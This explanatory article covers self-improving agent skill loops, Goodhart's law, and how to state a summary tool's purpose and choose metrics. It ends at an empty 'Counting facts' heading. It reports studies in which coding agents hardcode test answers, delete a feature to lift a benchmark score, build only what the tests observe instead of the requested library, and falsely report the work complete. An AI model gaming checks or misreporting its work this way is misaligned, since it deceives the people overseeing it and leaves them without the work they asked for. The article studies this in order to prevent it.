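# Improving an AI Agent's Skill Against a Proxy Metric: Why Summaries Grow Longer and How to Define the Goal

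## Skills, improvement loops and the summary tool that grew longer

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a file system or a web browser. Many agents use skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or summarising a report. Because a skill is mostly text, another agent can rewrite it. A developer can set up an improvement loop, in which an agent repeatedly changes the instructions, tries them out, scores the results and keeps the changes that score higher, all without human supervision.

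Whether the loop improves the skill depends on how well the score tracks what the developer wants. Often the score is a stand-in, such as the length of the output or the amount of information in it, and it can rise while the skill becomes less useful. For example, a summary tool's summaries may grow longer with every "improvement". Economists and anthropologists described this problem decades ago, and it is now called Goodhart's law.

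### What a skill contains

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched the skill format, and Agent Skills' *Specification* sets out its details. A skill is a folder that contains at least a SKILL.md file. The file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and describes, in up to 1,024 characters, what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions come next and can take any form, though the specification recommends step-by-step directions, sample inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents and templates.

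An agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it loads only the names and descriptions of its skills, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a skill fits the task, the agent loads the whole of SKILL.md, which authors should keep under 5,000 tokens, and it opens the other files only if it needs them. A long skill therefore uses more tokens every time it runs. Skill length, the size of the instruction file, is different from output length, the size of the text the skill produces. For example, adding one line that tells the agent to cover every section of the source barely lengthens the skill but may triple the length of the summary.

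According to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, most people who write skills are experts in their subject, not engineers, and have had no good way to tell whether an edit helped. An improvement loop is meant to check this automatically.

### One turn of the loop

Most of these loops are modeled on *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Karpathy (2026) gave an agent a small program that trains a language model and let it experiment overnight. The agent edits train.py, which contains the model and the training code. It must not edit prepare.py, because that file prepares the data and computes the score. A human writes the agent's instructions in program.md.

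In each turn, the agent changes train.py, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks one number, the validation bits per byte. This is roughly how many bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. The agent keeps the change if the number improves; otherwise, it discards the change and tries something else. It can run about twelve experiments an hour. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. The same 20 changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

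The five-minute limit saves time and also stops an agent from lowering the number simply by training for longer. Bits per byte does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so the agent also gains nothing by cutting the text into different tokens. Karpathy went on to suggest that a swarm of agents could work this way on any metric "that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient proxy, though some of these metrics have loopholes that are still open.

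Users soon carried the method over from training code to skills. The step was a short one, as Karpathy had already described program.md as a very lightweight skill. Lotte (2026), in *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill*, described how the software company Langfuse did it. The skill's own files took the place of train.py, a script that ran the skill on sample projects and scored the results took the place of prepare.py, and program.md still instructed the agent that did the editing. (The score more than doubled, and Langfuse then rejected some of the changes that had raised it.)

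*Autoresearch for Skills*, posted under the username olelehmann100kMRR, turns the whole procedure into a skill. The user supplies three to five test inputs and three to six yes-or-no checks on the output, and the agent runs the unedited skill to get a baseline. In each round of the loop that follows, the agent reads the outputs that failed, guesses at a cause and makes a single change to the skill. It then runs the skill again on the same inputs, five times by default, applies every check to every output and adds up the passes. If the total is higher, the agent keeps the changed skill as the new baseline. Otherwise, it restores the old version.

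The worked example is a skill that draws diagrams. Ten diagrams are each scored on four checks, so the maximum score is 40. The original skill scores 32. Adding a rule against numbered steps raises the score to 35, so the agent keeps the rule. A minimum font size makes the text more legible but spoils the colours, and the agent removes it when the score drops to 34. Replacing the word "pastel" with exact colour codes raises the score to 37. A list of forbidden colours doesn't change the score, so the agent removes it, and adding a sample diagram raises the score to 39.

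The editor is the model that proposes changes to the skill, and the gate is the rule for keeping or rejecting each change based on the score. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a stricter gate because the usual one compares only total scores. An edit can therefore pass even if it breaks cases that the skill used to handle, and the damage then becomes a permanent part of the skill.

### The summary skill

Suppose a company has a skill that summarises long reports so that its managers can decide whether each one needs attention. A typical report is 3,600 words long and takes fifteen minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The summary is 120 words long and takes half a minute. Someone then tells an agent to run an improvement loop on the skill and make it better, with no further instructions.

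When the agent compares old summaries with new ones, the easiest difference to detect is that one contains more. Its first edit tells the skill to include the report's key figures. The new summaries include them, so the agent counts this as progress and keeps the edit. It then adds a paragraph on methods, some background, the limitations, and the reasons behind each recommendation, and logs each addition as an improvement. Any one of these edits is defensible, and a manager might well have asked for it. But by morning the summaries are 1,200 words long and take five minutes to read, so the managers skim them, miss the main point and open the report anyway.

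The summaries grow longer because adding a true sentence from the report never reduces how much of the report's information a summary holds. If the loop scores summaries by information alone, nothing in the score stops a summary from growing until it has become the whole report and saves the manager no time. But a summary's value to the manager rises steeply over the first few sentences and at some point begins to fall.

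The purpose of the skill is what its designer wants the output to do for its reader, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here, the purpose is to let a manager make a sound decision in half a minute. The metric is the quantity that the loop computes and is meant to raise. Amount of information is a proxy, a metric that stands in for the purpose because the purpose is hard to measure directly; a script running overnight can't observe managers making decisions. Some loops wait for human feedback. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* describes a software company that collects human comments on its agent's code reviews before it revises the skill behind them. This is slower, and speed was much of the appeal of autoresearch.

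A common substitute for the human reader is a judge, a language model that scores outputs or picks the better of two. Anthropic's tool for skill authors includes judges that compare two versions of a skill without labels showing which is which. This removes one source of bias but not length bias, a judge's tendency to prefer the longer text even when the extra length adds nothing of value. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models most commonly earn undeserved reward by exploiting style, above all length.

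The agent could have worked out for itself that summaries should be short, but not how short, because that depends on the reader. A summariser skill on skills.sh offers five levels, from a single sentence to a structured document that cuts the source by only about 30%. Each level suits some readers, and the instruction "make it better" does not specify which one to aim for.

Developers often add a held-back test, which neither the editor nor the gate uses during the loop. In *Rep2Skill* (2026), for instance, the gate scores each candidate skill on one set of tasks, and the final result comes from a separate set. This guards against a skill that fits its test inputs too closely. But if the held-back test scores new reports by the same measure of information, the 1,200-word summaries will pass it easily. To catch this problem, the test has to measure something else, such as whether a manager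 makes the right decision after half a minute with the summary.

Parts of this story have happened elsewhere, most closely in model training, which adjusts the model itself rather than its instructions. In early trials for *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), summaries were up to five times the target length, and a reward tied to the number of tokens brought them back down. *SUMONE* (2026), a method for training a model to summarise an agent's past work, rewards a summary for how well hidden parts of the history can be rebuilt from it. Its designers expected that this reward alone might favour overly long summaries, so they subtracted a penalty for length from the start. Because the penalty was a precaution, it is evidence only of what specialists expect.

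*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent that edited a website to raise conversions, the number of visitors who take the step the site is built around. The agent judged its own edits and accepted six in a row. The first three raised conversions from 33 to 104. The next three, all textbook advice such as adding a customer testimonial, lowered them to 91. This is a single run, but it follows the same pattern as the summary skill, in which sensible edits were followed by edits that only sounded sensible.

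The closest report about skills is second-hand. *Ingest* (2026), a set of notes on an account by a practitioner named Nurijanian, reports that automatically generated test inputs and judges produced higher scores but worse behaviour. Behaviour improved after Nurijanian read the outputs and wrote judges based on the failures in them, although several other things changed at the same time. The error does not always lead to greater length. Arize's *How to evaluate and optimize agent skills with tracing and evals* describes a skill that cut token use by 27% and estimated cost by 44% but made the answers worse.

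### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated the idea in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. Goodhart wrote that any regularity people have observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that a measure of the money supply moves with inflation. When it starts to set policy by that measure, banks and borrowers change their behaviour and the link weakens.

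The more familiar wording comes from anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar sentence a year earlier. One of the article's examples is examinations, where the more good results are expected, the less they reveal about differences between students.

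Goodhart's version is clumsier but more useful for an improvement loop, because it starts from an observed regularity. People who write summaries for busy readers try to be brief, and among their summaries, the ones that capture more of the source are probably better. The loop selects for information but not for brevity, so it soon produces summaries unlike those the observation covered.

Goodhart also wrote "tend to", which Strathern's sentence drops. Some measures stay useful when optimized. Karpathy's agent optimized a single number through 700 experiments, and the changes it found still worked on a larger model. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a loop under enough pressure tends to satisfy the score instead of the real objective if the score is learnable and easier to satisfy. The summary skill meets both conditions. Adding a paragraph is much easier than deciding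 which 97% of a report a manager can do without.

### Bad scores, tampering and lack of ability

A loop can leave behind a poor skill for other reasons too, and they call for different remedies.

An agent can raise a badly chosen score without breaking any rule. Listen Labs, a company that uses AI to conduct interviews, describes an example in *Autoresearch At Listen*. Its software detected which emotions a person showed on video and when, but the benchmark scored only the emotions, not their timing. A coding agent told to raise the score deleted the timing feature, and the score rose by a few percentage points.

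Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, saw the same thing under more controlled conditions. They asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write a program that identifies Quran verses in error-ridden speech transcripts. Neither agent could edit the scorer. Codex reached an average error score of 0.007, against 0.078 for Claude Code, largely by writing the answers to individual test items into its program. It wrote in between 19 and 41 verse numbers in each run. In a second study, the researchers added a held-back test, told the agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another. The memorising stopped, but because the researchers made all four changes at once, we can't tell which of them was responsible.

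Tampering means interfering with the scorer, for instance by rewriting a test so that a bad output passes. Listen Labs warns that a coding agent may propose changes to the tests unless its instructions forbid this. The usual defence is to make the scorer read-only. That works against tampering, but as seen in the verse numbers, it doesn't stop an agent from raising its score by legitimate means that don't make the output more useful.

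A plain lack of ability is a different problem. Anthropic's skill for PDF files used to struggle with forms that had no fillable fields, because Claude had to place text at exact coordinates with nothing to guide it. The tests failed because the forms came out wrong, so the score accurately reflected whether the skill served its purpose, and the developers were able to identify the problem and fix it.

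A developer can often tell these cases apart by running an untouched copy of the scorer on the final outputs. If the agent tampered with the scorer, the untouched copy gives a lower score. If the model lacks the ability, the score was already low. If the metric was badly chosen, the score stays high, and only someone who knows what the output is for will notice the problem. In the summary case, the agent did not alter the scorer, and the model could write a good 120-word summary, since it had done so the evening before.

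## Stating what the summary is for

The instruction that started the overnight loop, "make it better", fits at least two jobs for the summary, which could serve as the half-minute briefing for managers or as a record of the original report. For example, a client might send the company some reports on condition that it deletes them after a month. If an auditor asks two years later what one of those reports warned about, only the summary will be left.

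A 1,200-word summary is far too long for the briefing but may be too short for the record. The auditor needs the methods, the limitations and the reasons behind each recommendation, which are the paragraphs the managers skimmed. Adding a paragraph on limitations improves the record but makes the briefing worse. The agent can't tell from the instruction or the report which of the two it is writing. The length of the old summary is only a weak clue, since the person who gave the instruction evidently wanted something to change.

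An agent can often guess what most people would want, but when two purposes fit everything it has seen, it has to ask, or someone has to tell it. *The Specification Paradox* (Sirqueira and Faciroli, 2026) makes the broader claim that language models do not infer an organisation's implicit objectives on their own, and that more capable models will therefore depend more on specifications written by people. That claim is wrong as stated, since measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that models infer a good deal.

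### The requirement gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the argument. It discusses software that an agent revises until an evaluator accepts it, much as in an improvement loop. The evaluator compares the software with the stated requirements under assumed conditions, such as a set of test inputs. The requirement gap is the difference between what the people responsible want and what the requirements state. The model gap is the difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones. Even a mathematical proof that the software meets its requirements closes neither gap, because the evaluator doesn't check for either.

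The summary skill has a requirement gap because nobody wrote down the half-minute requirement. It would also have a model gap if every test report were ten pages long but the managers' real reports were a hundred pages long.

Their main example is a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values under names. An agent told to speed one up made it about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's version calculated them on request and stored nothing that users gave it. The researchers admit that it had not occurred to them to require that the database store its users' data.

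A requirement gap can arise in several ways. Someone may leave a requirement out, as with the half-minute, or word it ambiguously, as with "better". Two requirements may conflict, as "mention every risk" and "stay under 120 words" do for a report with forty risks. A complete list can also go out of date, for instance when a new law makes managers care about privacy.

Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons why people can't close the gap by writing down everything they want in advance. First, much of what people want is tacit, so they find it easier to judge a particular summary than to state the rule they are applying. Second, they discover some of what they want only when they see results. For example, a company may realise that large refunds need human approval only after its agent has paid out its first four-figure one. Third, there are too many possible cases to judge them all beforehand.

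The company might instead train a model on the managers' past verdicts and use it in their place. Krentsel and colleagues object that such a model can match every past verdict and still be wrong on new cases. Suppose the managers have compared 200 pairs of summaries, all between 60 and 120 words long, and always preferred the one with more of the report's findings. A model that has learned "more findings are better" fits these verdicts, and so does one that has learned "more findings are better, provided the summary can be read in half a minute". The two models give the same verdicts on all 200 pairs but rate the 1,200-word summary differently, and that is the kind the loop goes on to produce.

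The argument does not apply to every task. If a circuit only has to add two 8-bit numbers and output the sum modulo 256, a designer can state this exactly and check every input. Writing a summary for a busy manager is a much less bounded task. Still, the argument shows only that nobody can certify that the gap is closed. A good guess may be right most of the time, which could be enough for a summary tool.

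### Inferring the purpose from behaviour

An agent might try to avoid the problem by watching what readers do. The company could log how long each manager spends on a summary and whether the manager then opens the report, and the agent could infer from the log what managers want.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't settle this. It describes a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, the rule by which the person acts. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows π and wants to recover R from the equation p(R) = π.

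This equation has too many solutions. Any reward function, paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π, reproduces the behaviour exactly, so no observation can rule that reward function out. Managers who skim a 1,200-word summary may want a short one and be acting sensibly, or they may want a long one but lack the patience to read it. Both explanations fit every click in the log, but they call for opposite edits. The mistake could also be serious, because whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

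Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not help identify what the person wants. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as a person who values nothing and acts from fixed habit, or a perfectly rational person who values exactly the actions they happened to take. For any sensible explanation, there is also one about equally simple in which the person wants the opposite but consistently acts against what they want, which produces the same behaviour.

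The proof assumes the observer knows the person's policy and surroundings perfectly, so more data would not help. It makes no assumptions about how people plan. The part about simplicity is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and the argument needs a "reasonable" one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or how they err that can't be learned from observation. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

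A language model is in a better position than the observer in the proof because it has learned from enormous amounts of text in which people say what they want and complain when they don't get it. It therefore starts with many of the assumptions that the observer lacks. Experiments are needed to determine how good those assumptions are.

### What models infer without help

A capable model has learned that executives tend to like short summaries and that the main point should come first. It can also read the material around the task, where a folder named "board briefings" or a manager's email complaining about length would clearly indicate one purpose.

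*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on collections of invented documents, such as invoices, receipts and letters from a shipping office. Each collection hid a logic puzzle. In one condition Eisner stated the question, and in another the models had to work out from the documents what they were supposed to do. GPT-6 Astra solved 80 of 100 puzzles with or without the question. GPT-6 Sol scored 14 points higher without it, while most of the other models scored between 9 and 37 points lower.

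The best models, then, have little trouble with an unstated task when the evidence determines what it is. In Eisner's puzzles it always does, because a program proves that only one solution fits each puzzle's documents. Nothing guarantees this for the summary skill. If the company's files contain the manager's email, a strong agent will probably find it and draw the right conclusion. But if they contain only reports and old summaries, the summary could be meant as either a briefing or a record, and a more capable agent would be no better able to tell which from the same files.

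Everyday requests fall in between. Someone who asks where a colleague is often wants to know whether the colleague is free. *AURA* (2026) tested 100 requests of this kind on a small, older model and had another model score how far each answer met the unspoken need, from 0 to 1. Literal answers scored 0.223. An ordinary agent that could look things up scored 0.733, and one that first made an explicit guess at the user's intent scored 0.804. When a further test removed the worked examples of such guesses, the advantage over the ordinary agent shrank to 0.035, too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the advantage seems to have come from the examples, which is encouraging for a designer who can supply some.

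Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured the same ability in prompts that developers build into applications. Models met 41.1% of the requirements that the prompt left out. Current models would probably do better, but the researchers also found that when the model or the wording of the prompt changed, underspecified prompts were twice as likely to get worse, sometimes by more than 20 points of accuracy. An improvement loop changes the wording on every turn. If a skill's summaries stay short only because the model guesses that they should, an unrelated edit may make them longer.

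The evidence closest to the summary skill comes from agents that write long research reports. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected queries from three junior researchers who reworded their requests after seeing a first answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first queries, 45% left out the scope, such as a period or a place, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer, such as its format or the criteria for a comparison. Wen, Dong and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark queries and gave both versions to three agents. When details were missing, the cited sources supported the agents' claims just as well, but the reports covered less of what the original query had asked for. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing the omission.

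One of their results is evidence against stating a purpose. Leaving out preferences did less damage than leaving out scope or terminology, and the loss was often not statistically significant. Preferences include depth and audience, which the summary instruction lacks. However, the score mainly measured how much of the expected content a report covered, so it would miss the problem that matters here, which is that a report can cover all of that content and still be ten times too long for its reader.

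### Asking the user

An agent that can't infer the purpose can ask for it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from programming tasks and found that agents did up to 74% better when they questioned the user than when they worked without interaction. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask only questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can answer. It matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Further questions often brought no improvement or made the results worse, and they took up more of the user's time.

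Agents seldom ask for clarification. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One was complete, and the others left the goal, the context or the constraints either vague or missing. In one vague version, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary of it. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context), for 20,160 runs in all. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the complete version, 25.0% with a vague goal and 12.5% with a missing one.

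Missing constraints caused a different problem. Agents finished these tasks about as often as fully specified tasks (77.5% of runs against 77.0%), but they broke the unstated rules in about 95% of runs and never both finished the task and kept the rules. The rules covered permitted actions and access to data, and an agent could hardly keep a rule it hadn't been given. Similarly, an agent that isn't told the time limit finishes a summary that looks complete but is too long.

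Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues assigned each run in which the agent asked a question the same system's average success rate on the complete task. For missing goals, this raises success from 12.5% to 36.6%. The remaining gap to 76.5% comes entirely from runs in which the agent never asked. For missing constraints, success rises only from zero to 3.2%, presumably because an agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect. The estimate assumes that an answer restores everything missing from the task, so it is probably too high. How often agents asked also varied by harness. Agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete tasks, while agents in the other three asked in about 10%.

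This reluctance can be reduced. *CLEAT* (2026), a training method for agents that work with users, produced an agent that asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions. The agent correctly judged whether a question was needed on about 84% of instructions, vague and complete combined. A designer who doesn't want to train a model can instead tell the agent to interview them before it starts.

The interview has to come first because the loop runs at night, when nobody is there to answer questions. For questions that come up later, Krentsel and colleagues recommend that the agent take only actions it can reverse. Edits to a skill are easy to reverse, so the agent could note its assumption, carry on and let the designer discard the result in the morning. Noting an assumption does not make the result good, however. In three of four comparisons, Wen and colleagues found larger losses when agents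 stated an assumption than when they noticed nothing, perhaps because agents state assumptions mainly when a request is especially unclear.

### Knowing the purpose without acting on it

Agents can also fail to act on information they already have. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often recognise ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they are ambiguous, but overwhelmingly answer such questions directly when asked to respond to them. Giving the models relevant documents makes them even less likely to ask what the user meant.

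One sentence about the reader at the top of the instructions would be enough if agents failed only because they didn't know who the summary was for. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports an experiment in which the instructions stated the purpose plainly, but the agents could also see a score that measured something else.

The task was to rebuild a data table, a web page component that displays rows and columns, in a different programming framework. The original's working code was available and showed exactly how the table should behave. The instructions called for a reusable library, a set of parts that other developers could build into their own pages, and ruled out "monolithic demos". The researchers scored the result with 222 automated tests of the table's behaviour in a browser. A library displays nothing until a page uses it, so the tests had to run on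 a demonstration page. A good solution would build the library and then a small page that called it.

Two agents did the task, both using GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each did three runs under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests and see which ones passed, and the instructions warned them to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal. The third condition dropped that warning and some other guidance. The researchers then checked whether each page used the library for four table features (selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation).

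| Condition | Agent | Tests passed out of 222, by run | Parts out of four with the library unused or missing, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No tests | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests and warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests and warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests, no warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Tests, no warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

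Without the tests, both agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. With the tests, the scores were nearly perfect, but in seven of the twelve runs the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page. In some of these runs the library had the same feature, but nothing used it. In others the library lacked the feature, and one GPT run produced a single 1,758-line file with no library. To confirm the finding, the researchers disabled the resizing code in two libraries. The GPT agent's page still passed all 29 resizing tests, while the Claude agent's page failed 12 of them.

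The agents had the same description of the library in every run, so ignorance of the request can't explain the difference. The GPT run that scored 161 supports this, because the agent could have run the tests but never did, and it built a proper library. In another run, the GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Several agents also reported at the end that the library was complete when the code showed otherwise.

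Claude kept to the library in all three runs with the warning and in one of the three without it, whereas GPT abandoned much of the library in every run in which it used the tests. But Claude also dropped work that the tests did not measure. All three of its runs without tests included its own unit tests and the file needed to publish the library, while none of its six runs with tests included either. Eighteen runs on one task can't show how common this behaviour is, as the researchers acknowledge, and newer models may behave differently. The runs do show that an agent can put a score ahead of a plainly written request, even when the score contains no errors and a correct solution would fully satisfy it.

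A larger benchmark provides similar but less clear evidence. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. The builders could test their work on a few example cases. The researchers then graded it on hidden cases, which also covered requirements missing from the examples. When the task was to build an agent from scratch, builders that finished development with scores of 90 or more averaged 9.9 out of 100 on the hidden cases. Some of this gap is overfitting to the examples, but the tasks are also hard, and even the best builder averaged only 19.1. Low scores may reflect lack of ability as much as neglect of the requirements.

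The designer also cannot rely on the agent to notice that it has drifted. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked models whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time, little better than chance. In the same study, agents had to complete chains of 20 programming requests. Sending them one outside message after each failure, saying only that the work had failed, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

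The instruction "write for a manager with half a minute" belongs in the agent's instructions, but that alone won't keep the summary short. If the gate keeps any edit that captures more information, the agent may optimize for the gate instead. The designer also has to base the score on the same statement, which is separate work that can't begin until the statement is written.

### What to write down

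Five questions separate the briefing from the record.

| Question | Briefing | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the reader? | A manager who can open the report | An auditor who will never see the report |
| What will the reader decide? | Whether the report needs attention today | Whether the company acted properly on what it knew |
| How much time does the reader have? | Half a minute | An hour if necessary |
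| What does the reader already know? | The project and its history | Nothing about the project |
| What does an omission cost? | Fifteen minutes with the report, or a missed risk | The information is gone for good |

The intended reader affects a summary's wording as well as its length. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) proposes a reader-centred way to evaluate summaries and includes a test in which a model rewrites a summary for a different audience at about the same length. A designer who specifies only a word limit could get 120 words of statistical terms that the manager can't use.

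The reader's decision determines which facts belong in the summary. A manager deciding whether to open a report needs the finding that would change that decision, not one that is merely interesting. The reader's time limits how many such facts fit. Half a minute allows 120 words, and time is the only answer in the table that converts directly into a number. The first facts to cut are those the reader already knows. In the overnight loop, the agent added background that every manager in the company knew.

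The easiest thing to forget to specify is how much harm an omission would do, and agents may not work this out themselves. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on 69 families of incomplete instructions for running computer systems. Hints about how much an action could affect only weakly influenced whether the agents overstepped. For the briefing, the designer might decide that missing a legal or safety risk is far worse than missing a cost saving, and that a false alarm wastes fifteen minutes of reading. This gives the agent a reason to keep one sentence over another when both won't fit.

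The statement should stay short. Yang and colleagues found that spelling out every requirement did not reliably help, because models can follow only so many instructions at once and requirements can conflict. Many details also make no difference. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built 285 incomplete versions of long tasks, ran agents on them, and found that only some of the omissions changed the outcome. The statement for the summary skill probably doesn't need to specify the heading style, but it does need to include the half-minute.

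Since people judge examples more easily than they state rules, the designer can draft the answers by looking at a few summaries. Close cases are the most useful, such as whether the manager would rather have 120 words that leave out a minor risk or 180 words that include it. The agent can help by writing such pairs. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, also recommends that any AI that turns intentions into rules list the assumptions it has added and the ambiguities it could not resolve, so that someone who knows the purpose can correct them.

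The finished statement for the briefing might read: "The reader is a department manager who knows the project but has not seen the report. After thirty seconds, the manager must decide whether to read it today, pass it on or ignore it. Put what matters most to that decision first, and leave out background. Never omit a legal or safety risk to make room for something else. If the report needs no action, say so and stop." An agent that reads this has no reason to mistake the briefing for the record, though the designer will probably have to revise the statement after seeing what the loop produces.

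## Choosing what to measure

Even after the designer has written down what the summary is for, the gate needs a number to compare before and after each edit. Researchers have scored summaries by their length, their overlap with a human-written summary, the facts they contain and how much people like them. These measures often rank the same two summaries differently.

Suppose a report contains 40 facts, and a manager needs five of them to decide what to do with it. As before, the manager has half a minute, enough to read 120 words, and reads from the beginning. Four versions of the skill each produce a summary.

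| Summary | Words | Facts | Needed facts | Facts per word | Needed facts in the first 120 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 | 4 | 0.100 | 4 |
| B | 120 | 10 | 5 | 0.083 | 5 |
| C | 300 | 22 | 5 | 0.073 | 2 |
| D | 60 | 8 | 2 | 0.133 | 2 |

C contains every fact the manager needs, but only one per 60 words, so the manager reaches just two before time runs out. D is short and dense but mostly about things the manager doesn't need. B is the best of the four for this reader. A gate that compares word counts or numbers of facts would keep C, and one that compares facts per word would keep D.

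### Overlap with a reference summary

An agent can raise its word count by repeating itself, so no designer would knowingly measure quality by word count. Word count matters here because several more plausible measures rise with it.

For years the standard measure was ROUGE, a family of scores that compare a summary with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. If the summary has L words, the reference has R words and they share O words, then for ROUGE-1:

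- recall = O / R
- precision = O / L
- F1 = 2O / (L + R), which combines the two

Recall rewards a summary for containing the reference's words and ignores everything else in it. The cheapest way to raise it is to hand over the whole report. Researchers switched to F1 around 2016, expecting it to penalise longer summaries, as Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) recount in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*

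The penalty for added words is weak because adding a passage raises ROUGE F1 whenever the share of its words that match the reference is more than half the current F1. Suppose a 60-word summary shares 24 words with a 60-word reference, for an F1 of 0.40. If the agent adds 40 words and only 10 of them match, F1 still rises to 0.425, even though the other 30 match nothing in the reference. Some of the matches will be words like "the" and "of".

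Making a summary longer can raise its score enough to be mistaken for a real improvement. In headline writing, a common baseline copies the first eight words of the source. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) reports that copying about 18 words instead raised ROUGE-1 F1 by 4.2 points.

Sun and colleagues measured the same effect by having several simple systems write summaries of 50 to 300 words for CNN and Daily Mail news articles. Recall kept rising with length, even for a system that picked sentences at random. F1 rose steeply, then declined slowly, and no system's F1 improved beyond about 100 words. According to *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), the human-written references for these articles average about 55 words, so F1 was still rising well past the length people chose.

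Sun and colleagues then re-scored 16 systems whose summaries averaged between 43 and 85 words, a range where the curve is steep. Over that range, the random system gained five points from length alone. To correct for this, they divided each system's F1 by the F1 of a random system with summaries of the same length, which changed some of the rankings. One system picked out sentences and scored 0.409 with summaries of 82 words. A variant that also compressed the sentences, to 43 words in total, scored 0.362. After the correction, the compressed version scored higher, 1.47 to 1.38. In an improvement loop that used plain F1 as its score, the gate would have rejected the compressed version.

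### Training a summariser to raise its ROUGE score

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) tested what happens when a summariser is trained to raise its ROUGE score. Three versions were trained on the same news articles. The first learned to imitate the human references word by word. The second started from the first and learned by trial and error to raise its ROUGE-L score. The third was trained towards both goals at once. Five people then rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

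| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE score and the worst ratings. Its summaries tended to end in fragments, such as "The race. To lead 2,000 laps." in one about a motor race. That summary still scored 50, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored about 42. Fragments barely lower the score because ROUGE counts matching words whether or not they form sentences.

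Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, and almost every summary reached the maximum length, often stopping mid-sentence. This is an early case of the summary tool whose output grows longer, with a numerical score as the goal instead of "make it better". Combining the two kinds of training lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.3 points but gave the best ratings of the three, so ROUGE was useful as one part of the objective.

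### Counting facts

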